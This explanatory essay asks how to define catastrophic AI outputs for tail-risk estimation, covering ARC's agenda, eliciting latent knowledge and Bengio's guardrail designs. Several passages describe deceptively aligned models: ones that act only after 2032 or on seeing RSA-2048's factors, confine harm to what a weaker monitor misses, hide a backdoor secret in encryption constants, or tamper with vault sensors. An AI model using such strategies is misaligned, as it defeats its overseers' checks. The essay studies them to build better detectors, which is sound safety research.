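# Defining catastrophic AI outputs by what the model itself knows

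## Rare catastrophes, detectors and what a model knows

A catastrophe detector is a function that takes an AI model's output and returns 1 if the output counts as catastrophic and 0 if it does not. AI safety researchers need one to estimate the probability that a model will do something terrible, because they must first define the event precisely. The function is hard to write because the output may be a long engineering plan with a harmful consequence that the model can foresee but no human reviewer or checking program can. Some researchers therefore propose that the detector use what the model itself knows about the consequences of its output.

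The proposal combines two lines of work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mostly on the theory of AI alignment, has been central to both. The first is tail-risk estimation, also called low-probability estimation, which means estimating how likely a model is to produce a catastrophic output when the chance is too small to show up in tests. The second is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

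### The engineering assistant

Developers usually train machine-learning systems to do well on average, but such a system can still, very rarely, produce a disastrous output. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI engineering assistant. A user supplies a project description, x, and the assistant, M, suggests an action, M(x). More generally, M stands for the policy, the AI model being judged. Users want help with many kinds of projects, but they never want a suggestion that leads to large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

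ARC defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, which is a stricter test than "very bad". Destroying all life on Earth is catastrophic in this sense, but ARC does not count a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, though the accident is plainly undesirable. People can tolerate some rate of ordinary failures and learn from them, but they can't take that approach to a failure that must not happen even once. The definition also applies to events in the world rather than the text of a suggestion, so whether a design is catastrophic depends on what happens after somebody builds it.

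The catastrophe detector, C, has to infer an output's consequences from its text. ARC assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe the assistant might suggest, and that developers can find a useful assistant that almost never triggers it. Without the second assumption, C could trivially satisfy the first by flagging everything. ARC also assumes that it is practical to use C in training but not to run it on every output afterwards. Blocking outputs can also be dangerous, because withholding a suggestion in an emergency with no safe fallback might itself be catastrophic.

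The last ingredient is the input distribution, D, a specified range of inputs together with their probabilities. The quantity to estimate is then

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is drawn from D.

In words, this is the probability that C outputs 1 on the assistant's suggestion for a project description drawn at random from D. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the same quantity in small language models. ARC's post on that work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives the engineering assistant's detector as an example of C and requires only that C be a computable yes-or-no property of outputs. If C needs the request to judge the answer, it can take x as an input too. Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* points out that if the model makes random choices, the random bits can be counted as part of the input.

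In the experiments that Hilton describes, the "catastrophe" was the model ranking one arbitrarily chosen word, such as "tree", as the most likely next word. This is a sensible way to test estimation methods, but it leaves out the detector. Hilton acknowledges that someone who solved the formal problem would still have to define the catastrophe.

### What ten thousand clean runs show

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw many inputs, run the model on them and count the catastrophes. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), a critical assessment, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi supposes a budget that covers 10,000 runs of the model and the detector. If the true risk is one in 100,000 per run, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 10,000 runs is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90 percent. If the true risk is one in a trillion, that chance is almost 100 percent. Seeing no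 catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence for the lower risk, because it is only about 1.1 times as likely as under the higher one.

The two risks differ by a factor of ten million. Over a billion uses, a risk of one in 100,000 means about 10,000 catastrophes, while a risk of one in a trillion means a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single catastrophe. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the clean record shows only that the risk is below roughly one in 3,300.

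Running more samples moves this limit but doesn't remove it. Hilton considers a tester who can run a model a billion times and a risk smaller than one in a billion. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) already treat probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as too small to estimate by plain sampling. Sampling can measure smaller probabilities in toy models. Hilton's team once ran a billion samples to learn the true probabilities, which they used to score methods that need less compute, but their models had only about a million parameters.

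Adversarial training works better than blind sampling. A red team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and the developers train the model until those inputs are harmless. This finds more bad inputs, but it still depends on finding them. Users will try things the red team did not think of, and some will search harder. ARC suggests treating the red team as a distribution. The red team's procedure turns random choices into inputs, so D can be the distribution of inputs the procedure might produce, and the formula then gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. That chance can be above zero even if no attempt has ever succeeded.

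To estimate how often a rare catastrophe is likely to occur, researchers need evidence other than examples of failure, and they hope to find it in the structure of the network. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which describes the agenda as of 2026, still includes the aim of inferring this frequency from the learned algorithm before seeing a single bad sample.

### Why so small a risk matters

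Even a one-in-a-trillion risk can matter, partly because of scale. Parulekar and Liu observe that with very heavy use, improbable events eventually become certain. Scale doesn't justify interest in probabilities so small that no realistic amount of use would bring the event about. For those, Hilton cites distribution shift, which he regards as the main reason for interest. The inputs a model receives after release differ from those in the test, and something nearly impossible under D may become common after release. The estimate is then mainly a sign that the model can produce a catastrophic output at all, rather than a forecast of how often it will.

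ARC concedes that an estimate for a fixed D may provide very little information about how often the model will act catastrophically in practice. A questioner at Hilton's talk asked why the probability on ordinary inputs should represent what happens on adversarial ones. Hilton replied that every kind of adversarial training needs somebody to come up with plausible situations. That seems right, but it shows only that tail-risk estimation is no worse than its rivals in this respect.

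ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it believes it is being tested so that it can pursue other aims later. Hilton gives the example of a model that works out the current year from every input. It does what its developers want until 2032, then does something else entirely. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model would probably notice other details that did not fit, such as an unlikely president. With an estimation method, testers could instead randomise the president's name and anything else they were unsure of, then estimate the probability that some combination would convince the model it was 2032 or later. They would not have to produce a convincing forgery themselves.

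ARC argues that such a model can be detected by estimating how likely it is to act catastrophically in a test. However well the model distinguishes tests from real use, it will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it has some small probability of acting catastrophically there. A benign model's probability is far smaller, because catastrophic actions are complicated and no system would design a doomsday device by accident. If ARC is right, even a quite inaccurate estimate can distinguish the two models.

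A deceptive model also does not need to recognise tests. It could cause a catastrophe on a randomly chosen one in, say, ten million inputs. A hundred thousand tests would then have about a 1 percent chance of exposing it, while a billion uses would lead to about a hundred catastrophes.

This reasoning does not cover some deceptive strategies. Matolcsi recounts an old example of Paul Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors immediately, but no tester can write them down, and any D that a tester constructs will give them an astronomically small probability. Even a correct estimate would therefore be too small to act on.

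ARC acknowledges the gap and hopes the estimator can come to understand the future inputs as well as the model does, a task it describes as closely related to ELK. So the model's knowledge already enters the calculation through D, apart from the question of what C should know. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists a related question among its open research problems: whether an AI system contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously.

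### The diamond in the SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration of ELK. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes footage from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best by human standards. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge them by the predicted footage.

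One of these sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal, so the people watching would approve.

The predictor, however, correctly predicted that the camera would still show a diamond after somebody tampered with it, and to do that it had to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. This is latent knowledge, information that a model holds and uses but does not necessarily state, and ELK is the problem of training the model to report it. A truthful "no" when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

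Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras, which would help, but they do not want to rely on cameras alone. A sufficiently capable system might defeat any set of sensors, and the owners would be adding equipment to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. Training the model to answer questions has a different problem. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and a model trained on those answers may report what a person would believe instead of what it knows.

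Christiano and colleagues don't formally define "knows". They use examples where nobody would dispute whether the model knows something, and they consider only questions that already make sense to people.

In 2024, ARC returned to the vault example and proposed a remedy that doesn't rely on the model's knowledge. Even a very skilled thief might slip up once in a trillion attempts and leave tampering that an ordinary detector can see. If developers could estimate the probability of such detectable tampering and train the system to reduce it, they might get a vault that defends its sensors without having seen a sophisticated attack. The approach requires a detector that has at least some chance of noticing the tampering.

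### When only the policy understands the harm

The engineering assistant can end up in the same position as the vault. Suppose a user asks for a new refrigerant, and the assistant proposes a compound that passes every standard test but that the assistant predicts will destroy the ozone layer within decades. An outside detector, perhaps a weaker model that the developers trust, judges the proposal without the assistant's internal knowledge. If it cannot follow the chemistry, it returns 0. P(C(M(x)) = 1) is the probability that the detector flags an output, so even an exact calculation of it would leave out catastrophes like this one that the detector misses.

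Alternatively, C could be a knowledge-relative detector, meaning that its verdict depends on what M knows about the consequences of its own output. Formally, this is a small change, since C only receives something more than M(x), perhaps M's answers to questions or a record of its internal activity. But ARC recommended tail-risk estimation partly because its target is mathematically well defined, whereas ELK requires predicting an informal concept such as "diamond". The target is well defined only if C is, and a C that depends on what M knows requires a definition of knowledge precise enough to compute. The detector's verdicts may also change whenever developers retrain M, so a falling estimate could mean that M is safer or only that its knowledge has become harder to find.

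ARC has put little work into this side of the problem because in 2024 it thought researchers were more likely to fail at estimation than at finding a specification of catastrophe worth estimating. The 2026 account describes choosing what to align a model to, including which outputs are good and which are unacceptable, as the most neglected part of the agenda. So it remains open whether C can use an understanding that only the policy has, and whether the probability would still be well defined if it did. Anyone who wants that probability may have to solve ELK first.

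## Deciding whether an outside detector is enough

The first choice in building a catastrophe detector is whether it needs the policy's knowledge. An outside detector is simpler and is the Alignment Research Center's default. In its plan, a weaker AI model that the developers trust checks each action the stronger model, M, suggests.

A weaker model seems a poor judge of a stronger one, so ARC proposes giving the weaker model four advantages. It can have more time to think than M had, enough to examine each part of the action in detail. It can question M about what the parts are for and check the answers for inconsistencies. It can run its own experiments to test M's claims and look for side effects. It can also be conservative and flag any part it does not understand as potentially catastrophic.

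M expects the refrigerant to destroy the ozone layer, but a weaker model that only read the proposal would probably miss the danger. With more time, the weaker model could work out what happens to the compound in the upper atmosphere. It could also ask M why it preferred this compound to a similar one, or have a laboratory expose a sample to ultraviolet light and measure what it releases. If it were still unsure, it could flag the compound anyway.

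Questioning M brings some of M's knowledge into the process, but the weaker model doesn't have to assume the answers are true, because a contradiction between them counts against the proposal whichever answer is true. A detector that relied on M's description of what the compound does would be knowledge-relative.

### Missed harms and false alarms

Even with these advantages, ARC says it does not know how to build a detector that would have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and would almost never be triggered by a useful M. It describes two ways the weaker model could fail.

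A weaker model used as the detector C could miss a catastrophe because M is much more capable. A low chance of detection is tolerable, since a detector that rarely catches harm can still help to tell a deceptive model from a benign one. The problem is serious when C has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions. If M knows which actions these are, a deceptive M can limit its harmful actions to these and appear benign. Without that knowledge, M would sometimes choose an action that C catches. Training might supply the knowledge, because penalties for the harms C notices also give M information about the harms C misses.

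The weaker model could also flag harmless actions. ARC compares this to the way a specially altered picture can make an image classifier give almost any wrong label. Some harmless engineering plans might confuse the weaker model in the same way, and a benign M might occasionally produce one. Suppose benign and deceptive versions of M both do this once in a million outputs, and the deceptive one also slips up and suggests a real catastrophe once in a billion. The detector would fire 1,000 times per billion outputs for the benign model and 1,001 times for the deceptive one. Telling them apart would require an estimate accurate to about a tenth of a percent, but ARC hopes a rough estimate will be enough.

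A conservative detector misses fewer harms but raises more false alarms. It also limits what M can be used for, because a very capable assistant's most valuable suggestions are likely to include some that a weaker model can't follow. If developers trained M never to trigger such a detector, M might suggest only what the weaker model could already understand.

### Hard to recognise or impossible to recognise

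The harm from the refrigerant is hard to recognise, but the evidence for it is available to anyone. The harm follows from the compound's structure and chemistry, which an outside judge can study or test. More time, better instruments or a stronger judge could reveal it. A knowledge-relative detector might find the harm faster, but the builder doesn't need one.

Suppose a government asks M to design an encryption standard for the system that controls its nuclear weapons. The standard contains several large fixed numbers. M could choose them at random, or it could calculate them from a secret that would let anyone who held it forge commands. If the scheme is well designed, nobody can feasibly determine from the numbers which method M used. The same numbers would be safe if they had been drawn at random and nobody knew the secret. A detector that sees only M(x) must give the same result in both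 cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. This case needs a knowledge-relative detector, because the danger comes from something M knows that the output does not reveal.

A conservative outside detector could flag every standard whose numbers did not come from a public procedure that others can repeat. That would work, but only because people already know that such numbers can hide a secret. Nobody can write a rule like this for a kind of harm that only M has thought of.

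Many cases probably lie somewhere in between. M might propose an economic policy that it expects to lead to a war through a long series of market and political reactions. Nothing about this is secret, but a weaker judge may be unable to predict the reactions, and no experiment short of adopting the policy would show them. The harm would then be impossible for that judge to recognise, though it might only be hard for a judge as capable as M. So a builder can deal with some apparently impossible cases by improving the judge, but no improvement would help with the encryption standard if the judge still saw only the numbers.

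ARC gave specification low priority in 2024 because it thought estimation was more likely to fail. A specification only had to be worth estimating, and a detector that covers only the hard cases could meet that requirement. ARC's judgement is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing what to work on first, but it isn't evidence that an outside detector would catch harms that only M understands. To catch those harms, ARC hoped to strengthen an imperfect detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an action looked benign because M had selected it to look that way.

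### The case for an independent judge

An outside detector can specify the event completely. ARC gives the example of "M writes buggy code", which a tester can define by giving M's output to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, asking whether the code contains any bugs, and checking whether the response ends in "YES". As long as the tester fixes the version of GPT-4 and accounts for any randomness in its answers, the event is a mathematical property of M's output. GPT-4 will sometimes be wrong about bugs, but the event being estimated is still exactly defined. "M knows that this code is harmful" has no comparably exact definition yet.

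The judge also stays the same when developers retrain M, whereas a detector that depends on what M knows may change. If the estimate falls after retraining, M's outputs must have changed, though they may only have become better at passing the judge.

A fixed judge also lets researchers compare models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests and used the same judge for all of them. When each model gave only its most likely response, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0 percent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 percent. That difference between the models would be hard to interpret if each model's own understanding of harm had determined which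 responses counted as harmful.

Finally, an independent judge does not rely on the honesty of the system it judges. This matters most when M is deceptive, because it then has a reason to misreport what it knows. ARC's weaker model may question M, but it can check M's answers against experiments and flag whatever remains unclear. A detector that depends on M's own assessment needs another protection against lies.

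### The judges that researchers use now

Recent tail-risk studies all use outside judges. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues use the StrongREJECT benchmark's own judge, a language model trained for the purpose. It gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as harmful. For sycophancy and hallucination, they use GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, to rate both the coherence of a response and the strength of the trait from 0 to 100. A response counts as showing the trait only if both ratings are at least 50.

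*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini and a classifier built on Llama-2-13B. The classifier's instructions exclude vague or very short responses and, for programming requests, require actual code. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a toxicity classifier for children's stories and the StrongREJECT judge for harmful requests. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study responses that consume excessive computing resources. They score severity from the response alone. They tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of those last two, so a detector that needed access to it would have ruled them out.

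These judges suit the harms in question, which are mostly visible in the response. A reader can recognise instructions for a scam, for example. The studies don't test whether a judge can recognise a plan whose harm appears only after somebody carries it out.

In the method of Angell and colleagues, harms that the judge misses are also missing from the estimate. They alter the target model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often. They sample from this version and weight each flagged response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The average weight, counting unflagged responses as zero, is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would flag the original model's responses. If the judge misses some kind of harm, those responses count as zero however many the unsafe version produces.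 The judge also helps to select the unsafe version, so the search favours harms the judge already recognises. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection.

### A separate model that predicts harm

An outside judge can be at least as capable as the policy. Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have proposed a separate model, with no goals of its own, that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm. It could serve as C if a builder chose a probability above which an output counts as catastrophic. Bengio's group intends it mainly as a guardrail that checks actions as the system runs, whereas ARC assumes that checking every output would be too expensive.

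*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a judge that gives each candidate theory of the world a probability based on the evidence, then reports the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every more likely theory. If the true theory is among the candidates and α is small enough, there is a high probability that it will always remain plausible. As long as it does, the real risk is no higher than the judge's figure.

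Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent, and the risk of an action under each is 0.1, 1 and 90 percent, respectively. With α at 0.1, the least likely theory drops out and the judge reports a risk of 1 percent. With α at 0.04, that theory stays in and the judge reports 90 percent. A weighted average would give about 5 percent.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions, and an unusually high reward caused an explosion. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward, while with α close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The same trade-off between missed harms and false alarms applies to ARC's weaker model.

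They also consider a judge that learns from records of harm. Two theories may agree on all the evidence so far, although one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when somebody records it. If the recording system fails, the new data will favour the theory about records. Until then, a cautious judge can keep both theories in its plausible set and try to prevent the first act of tampering with the recording system, provided that the theory about real harm treats tampering as harmful. The problems they leave open include how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

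Bengio's later work develops this judge into a design called Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the design's central component, the Predictor. The Predictor's training data distinguish "someone claimed that this compound is safe" from "this compound is safe", so that it can estimate whether a claim is true instead of imitating what people say. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world. When another system proposes an action, the Predictor estimates how likely the action is to cause a specified harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if it would make that harm too much more likely than doing nothing would.

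The Predictor does not read M's internal knowledge, so it would share M's understanding only if its own data supported the same conclusion and it had enough computing power to reach it. The Predictor could be enough for the refrigerant, since the relevant chemistry is public. Bengio and colleagues argue that the design can predict as well as an ordinary language model with the same data and computing power. If they are right, a builder could close much of the gap between judge and policy by training a Predictor as capable as M, but would have to pay for a second large model.

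The encryption standard would still be a problem, because M's secret would not be in the Predictor's data. The Predictor could estimate the chance that a model like M would hide a secret in the numbers. In *Introducing LawZero*, about the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, Bengio compares such a system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. A psychologist can know that somebody is likely to lie without knowing whether a particular statement is a lie. The Predictor might therefore reject the standard as too risky, but it would also reject the same numbers if M had chosen them honestly.

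The 2026 safety argument excludes honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, which are the kind of error that matters most here. It gives an upper bound on the probability that training will produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would make the specified harm much more likely even with the guardrail in place. The bound multiplies the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training, by a factor for how much training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. But a Predictor that missed the ozone damage because it had seen too little atmospheric chemistry would not violate the guarantee.

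The Predictor may also have latent knowledge. It must reason through plain-language statements, each with a probability that affects the final answer, which should expose much of what it relies on. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of its internal representations might contain beliefs it can't express in such statements, so they claim only to have partly mitigated the ELK problem. They argue that their guarantee does not require a full solution.

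The design also needs a definition of catastrophe. Designers can describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the Predictor can allow for several interpretations of that description, but Bengio and colleagues leave open how to choose the event. They consider this so difficult that a definition that held up under optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

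## Writing a definition that depends on what the model knows

A builder who wants the detector to use M's knowledge can start from a short definition:

C(x, M(x), M) = 1 if M's own information implies that the output M(x) leads to large-scale harm, and 0 otherwise.

C now takes the request, the output, and M itself, meaning M's weights and whatever it computed while producing the output. The quantity to estimate becomes P(C(x, M(x), M) = 1), with x still drawn from D.

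"Large-scale harm" is as hard to define here as it is for an outside detector. The terms "M's own information" and "implies" add new difficulties. Both arise in the Alignment Research Center's example, where a model might know the scientific fact that a refrigerant ruins the ozone layer and people might not. Suppose M has learned that the refrigerant it proposes survives in the lower atmosphere, that ultraviolet light higher up splits chlorine off it, and that a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. These facts imply that heavy use would damage the ozone layer, but M may never have put them together.

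The definition is too broad if "implies" covers everything that follows logically. The factors of RSA-2048 follow from the number itself, so a model that had memorised the number would count as knowing its factors. Matolcsi raises a similar problem with a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. That model should not count as knowing Newton's theory of gravity. The definition therefore needs a limit on reasoning, such as the amount of computation that M could have spent on the request.

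The definition also needs a threshold τ, because M will rarely be certain. Let q be the probability of large-scale harm that follows from M's information within the limit, and let C return 1 if q is at least τ. For example, if τ is 10 percent and M's information gives a 30 percent chance of serious ozone damage, C returns 1. For some requests, q should be the increase in risk over doing nothing, as in Bengio's guardrail. M's information might give a 28 percent chance of war if M does nothing and a 30 percent chance if a government adopts the economic policy M proposes. In that case q would be 2 percent, the increase due to the policy.

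M's information is still undefined. "Knows" can be read in at least five ways, and the same refrigerant can be classified differently depending on the reading.

### A belief that M plans with

On the narrowest reading, M knows about the ozone damage only if it believes the compound causes that damage and uses this belief to decide what to do. Testers can check by changing the belief and seeing whether M's plan changes. Suppose M has been steering the user away from atmospheric tests. If M stops after the testers give it convincing evidence that the compound breaks down harmlessly near the ground, it was probably acting on the belief.

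Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) describes a way to infer such beliefs from behaviour. If a program chooses a move in a chess position, we can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it would have to believe for the move to make sense, perhaps that black would win a particular line of play. The inferred beliefs depend on the assumed goal. If the program were trying to look like a human player, the same move would reveal its beliefs about what a human would do. Likewise, M's choice of compound suggests that it expects ozone damage if M wants to harm people, but reveals nothing about ozone if M wants only cheap cooling.

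This reading fails when M is indifferent to the harm. Suppose M has worked out that the compound will destroy the ozone layer but gives this no weight, because its training rewarded only low cost and cooling power. Changing the belief would not change the proposal, so C returns 0, even though M knew about the harm by any ordinary standard. A detector built this way would catch a malicious model but miss an indifferent one, which could do just as much damage to the ozone layer.

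### A fact that a probe can decode

A broader reading counts as knowledge anything that can be decoded from M's internal activity while it handles the request. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers could train a probe on compounds whose effect on ozone they already know, then test it on compounds left out of its training. If the probe worked, it could catch the indifferent M.

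It could also wrongly flag a model that had never considered ozone. M's activations have to represent the compound's structure, and the ozone damage depends on that structure. A powerful enough probe could do the chemistry itself, in which case the knowledge would be in the probe. Christiano tries to exclude this by requiring that a reasonable method of ascribing beliefs not do the "hard work" itself, but he relies on examples rather than an exact rule.

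One of his examples is a program that predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the program in a sense has detailed beliefs about them, but somebody still has to translate the positions of atoms into facts about people. M would be in the same position if it simulated the compound's reactions in the upper atmosphere and never summarised the result as "ozone damage".

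The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a belief. It should be accurate on matters where one would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the model does not treat both a statement and its negation as likely. It should be uniform, so that it works the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its outputs.

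The probe that does its own chemistry fails the last criterion because nothing M does depends on the probe's conclusion. The indifferent M is a harder case because its belief about ozone didn't affect this proposal, but might affect its answers to questions about the atmosphere. For a catastrophe detector, it seems better to require only that M uses the belief somewhere, even if not in the output being judged.

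### A disposition to answer or act

A builder could also ignore M's internals and say that M knows a fact if it would answer or act as if the fact were true. Testers would ask M about the compound in several ways and give it choices that depend on the answer. For example, they might ask it to choose a refrigerant for a company that must pay for any ozone damage it causes. If M avoids the compound there but recommends it to everyone else, it behaves as though it knows that the compound damages ozone.

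The simplest version is to ask M and accept the answer. Christiano uses this method for the question-answering systems he hopes to rely on, but he treats it only as a sufficient condition for belief. Asking would miss the beliefs of a Spanish speaker questioned in English or of anyone who was lying. If a deceptive M denied the ozone damage, a detector that accepted its answers would output 0, even if a probe could find the belief.

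M may also know things it cannot put into an answer. In *Inaccessible information*, Christiano imagines a model that predicts what Alice will say next by using a detailed representation of her thoughts. The model may be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?", but people could learn something indirectly by asking it what she would say under different conditions. Similarly, an M that could not answer a question about ozone damage might still predict what instruments over Antarctica would record after thirty years of refrigerant sales.

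Sometimes the answers conflict. M might call the compound harmful in a chemistry exam and safe in a sales brochure. If a bilingual system gives different answers in Spanish and English, Christiano is willing to say it has two sets of beliefs. A cautious detector could then return 1 if either set included the harm. But M would also call a harmless compound deadly if asked to write dialogue for a frightened character, so the builder still has to decide which conditions count.

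### What training put into the weights

Researchers at ARC sometimes talk about what "SGD knows". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The procedure has no beliefs, but the data determine which weights it arrives at, so the weights can carry information that the model never states. ARC includes rules of thumb among the things a model learns, such as which moves to consider in Go when the board looks a certain way. A player can follow such a rule without being able to state it.

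In the refrigerant case, suppose M's training rewarded compounds that passed a laboratory test for ozone damage, but the test missed one kind of reaction. Training would then still reward compounds that damaged ozone through this reaction, and M could come to favour the reaction without representing ozone. To check for this, developers could repeat the training with a test that detected the reaction. If the new M no longer favoured it, that would show that the gap in the old test had shaped the original M's weights, but not that anything inside M had predicted the harm.

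Evan Hubinger extends this in *Nuances with ascription universality*. He starts with a system whose hidden reasoning contradicts its stated beliefs, then replaces it with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The table takes the same deceptive actions but contains no reasoning to inspect. If the table recommends the refrigerant because the system that wrote it expected the ozone damage, searching the table for a belief will find nothing.

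Hubinger doesn't expect real models to be giant tables, but he thinks something similar could happen when a powerful system trains another to reproduce its behaviour. He concludes that researchers may need to see into the training process as well as the finished model. Christiano responded that an overseer could easily know more than the table but might find it much harder to match the process that produced it, and that researchers should worry about this process.

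Matolcsi doubts that anyone has explained the idea well enough to use. ARC usually answered worries about precision by saying that its estimates only had to be as good as what the model knows. He considers interpreting knowledge as probabilities that are built into the model by whatever makes it perform well, rather than by chance, but then takes this back and admits that he was repeating half-remembered words. After trying very hard for a year at ARC, he still could not explain what it meant to know as much as SGD knows. He does think the phrase makes sense for a scheming model that explicitly estimates when its chance to act will come, but he thinks extracting that estimate is more or less the ELK problem again.

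His confusion is a serious objection to using the concept in a definition, though it doesn't prove that the concept is meaningless. If a researcher who spent a year on the agenda could not say what the standard required, an outsider could hardly check whether a detector met it.

ARC's thinking has since become more definite. It hopes to learn every fact about the environment needed to predict the model's errors in training, because this should include at least everything the model could have learned. Ozone chemistry would then count if it helped predict how well M did on its training data. This test is usable in principle, but it may also count facts that M could have learned but didn't, so it comes closer to what M *could* know than to what it does know.

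### An overseer that knows whatever M knows

The remaining approach requires M's overseer to know everything M knows, instead of requiring the builder to decide which of M's internal states are knowledge. C returns 1 if that overseer expects the output to cause large-scale harm.

This approach grew out of the problem of informed oversight. *Informed oversight*, a 2016 wiki entry, considers an agent A that takes an action y and an agent B that has to estimate the action's value, U(y). One attempted solution is to show B the thinking behind A's action, so that B can use all of A's information. But B must then understand something about how A's mind is built, and the entry looks for a solution that assumes less.

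A more capable overseer does not solve the problem by itself. In an early example from Christiano, an AI system that is supposed to write original work copies from an existing book. Even an overseer smarter than the system may have no practical way to find out which book it copied. Similarly, if M based its refrigerant on an obscure measurement in its training data, a smarter overseer might not be able to find that measurement.

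By 2019 Christiano had turned the requirement into a property he called ascription universality. In *Towards formalizing universality* he admits that he has no idea how to define knowledge, so he compares sets of beliefs instead. Being better informed than M can't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact moves some estimates in the wrong direction. For example, learning that a compound contains chlorine should raise anyone's estimate of its danger to ozone, even if the compound happens to break down before it reaches the ozone layer.

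Christiano instead defines "better informed" from the point of view of an observer. Let E₁ stand for the overseer's expectations, E₂ for the expectations ascribed to M, and E for the observer's. The overseer epistemically dominates M if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The overseer dominates M if, whatever the observer learns about what the two believe, its best estimate of X is the estimate it expects the overseer to have. Let X be 1 if the refrigerant damages the ozone layer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer gives a 2 percent chance of damage while M's internal calculations give 90 percent. If the overseer dominates M, the observer stays at 2 percent, because it trusts that the overseer has already accounted for the basis of M's figure. If the observer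 would move towards 90 percent, it must think M's figure reflects something the overseer missed.

The overseer has to pass this test for every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to M. Christiano is deliberately generous about which ways to include, and counts beliefs inferred from M's plans, its answers or its activations. He does not try to find out what M "really" believes. He also considers inferring beliefs from how an output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, then in some sense it knows that 113327 is prime. He is not sure that this can be made precise, because 113327 could not have been anything but prime.

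No single overseer could dominate every possible computation, so a more powerful model needs a more powerful overseer. Christiano therefore uses a family of overseers, where A[M] is the one that judges model M. He hopes A[M] would need to be only slightly more powerful than M. In practical versions, A[M] could inspect M's internals or be trained alongside M.

He explains how such an overseer might keep up by starting with a rule that training selected because it predicted the data well. Suppose the rule links certain chemical bonds to ozone loss. An overseer with the same data can calculate how likely the data would be if the rule were true, use Bayes' theorem to conclude that the rule is probably true, and apply it to the refrigerant. Even if the overseer doesn't understand the rule, it can't dismiss it on those grounds, because the rule's record is a reason for anyone to trust it. ARC now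 speaks of an "epistemically competitive" overseer and hopes to build one by recording facts as M learns them in training.

The verdict can differ from all the others when the overseer knows more than M. If M has never learned any atmospheric chemistry and the overseer has, C returns 1 for a harm that M could not have foreseen. This helps prevent the harm but makes the result less useful as evidence that M is deceptive.

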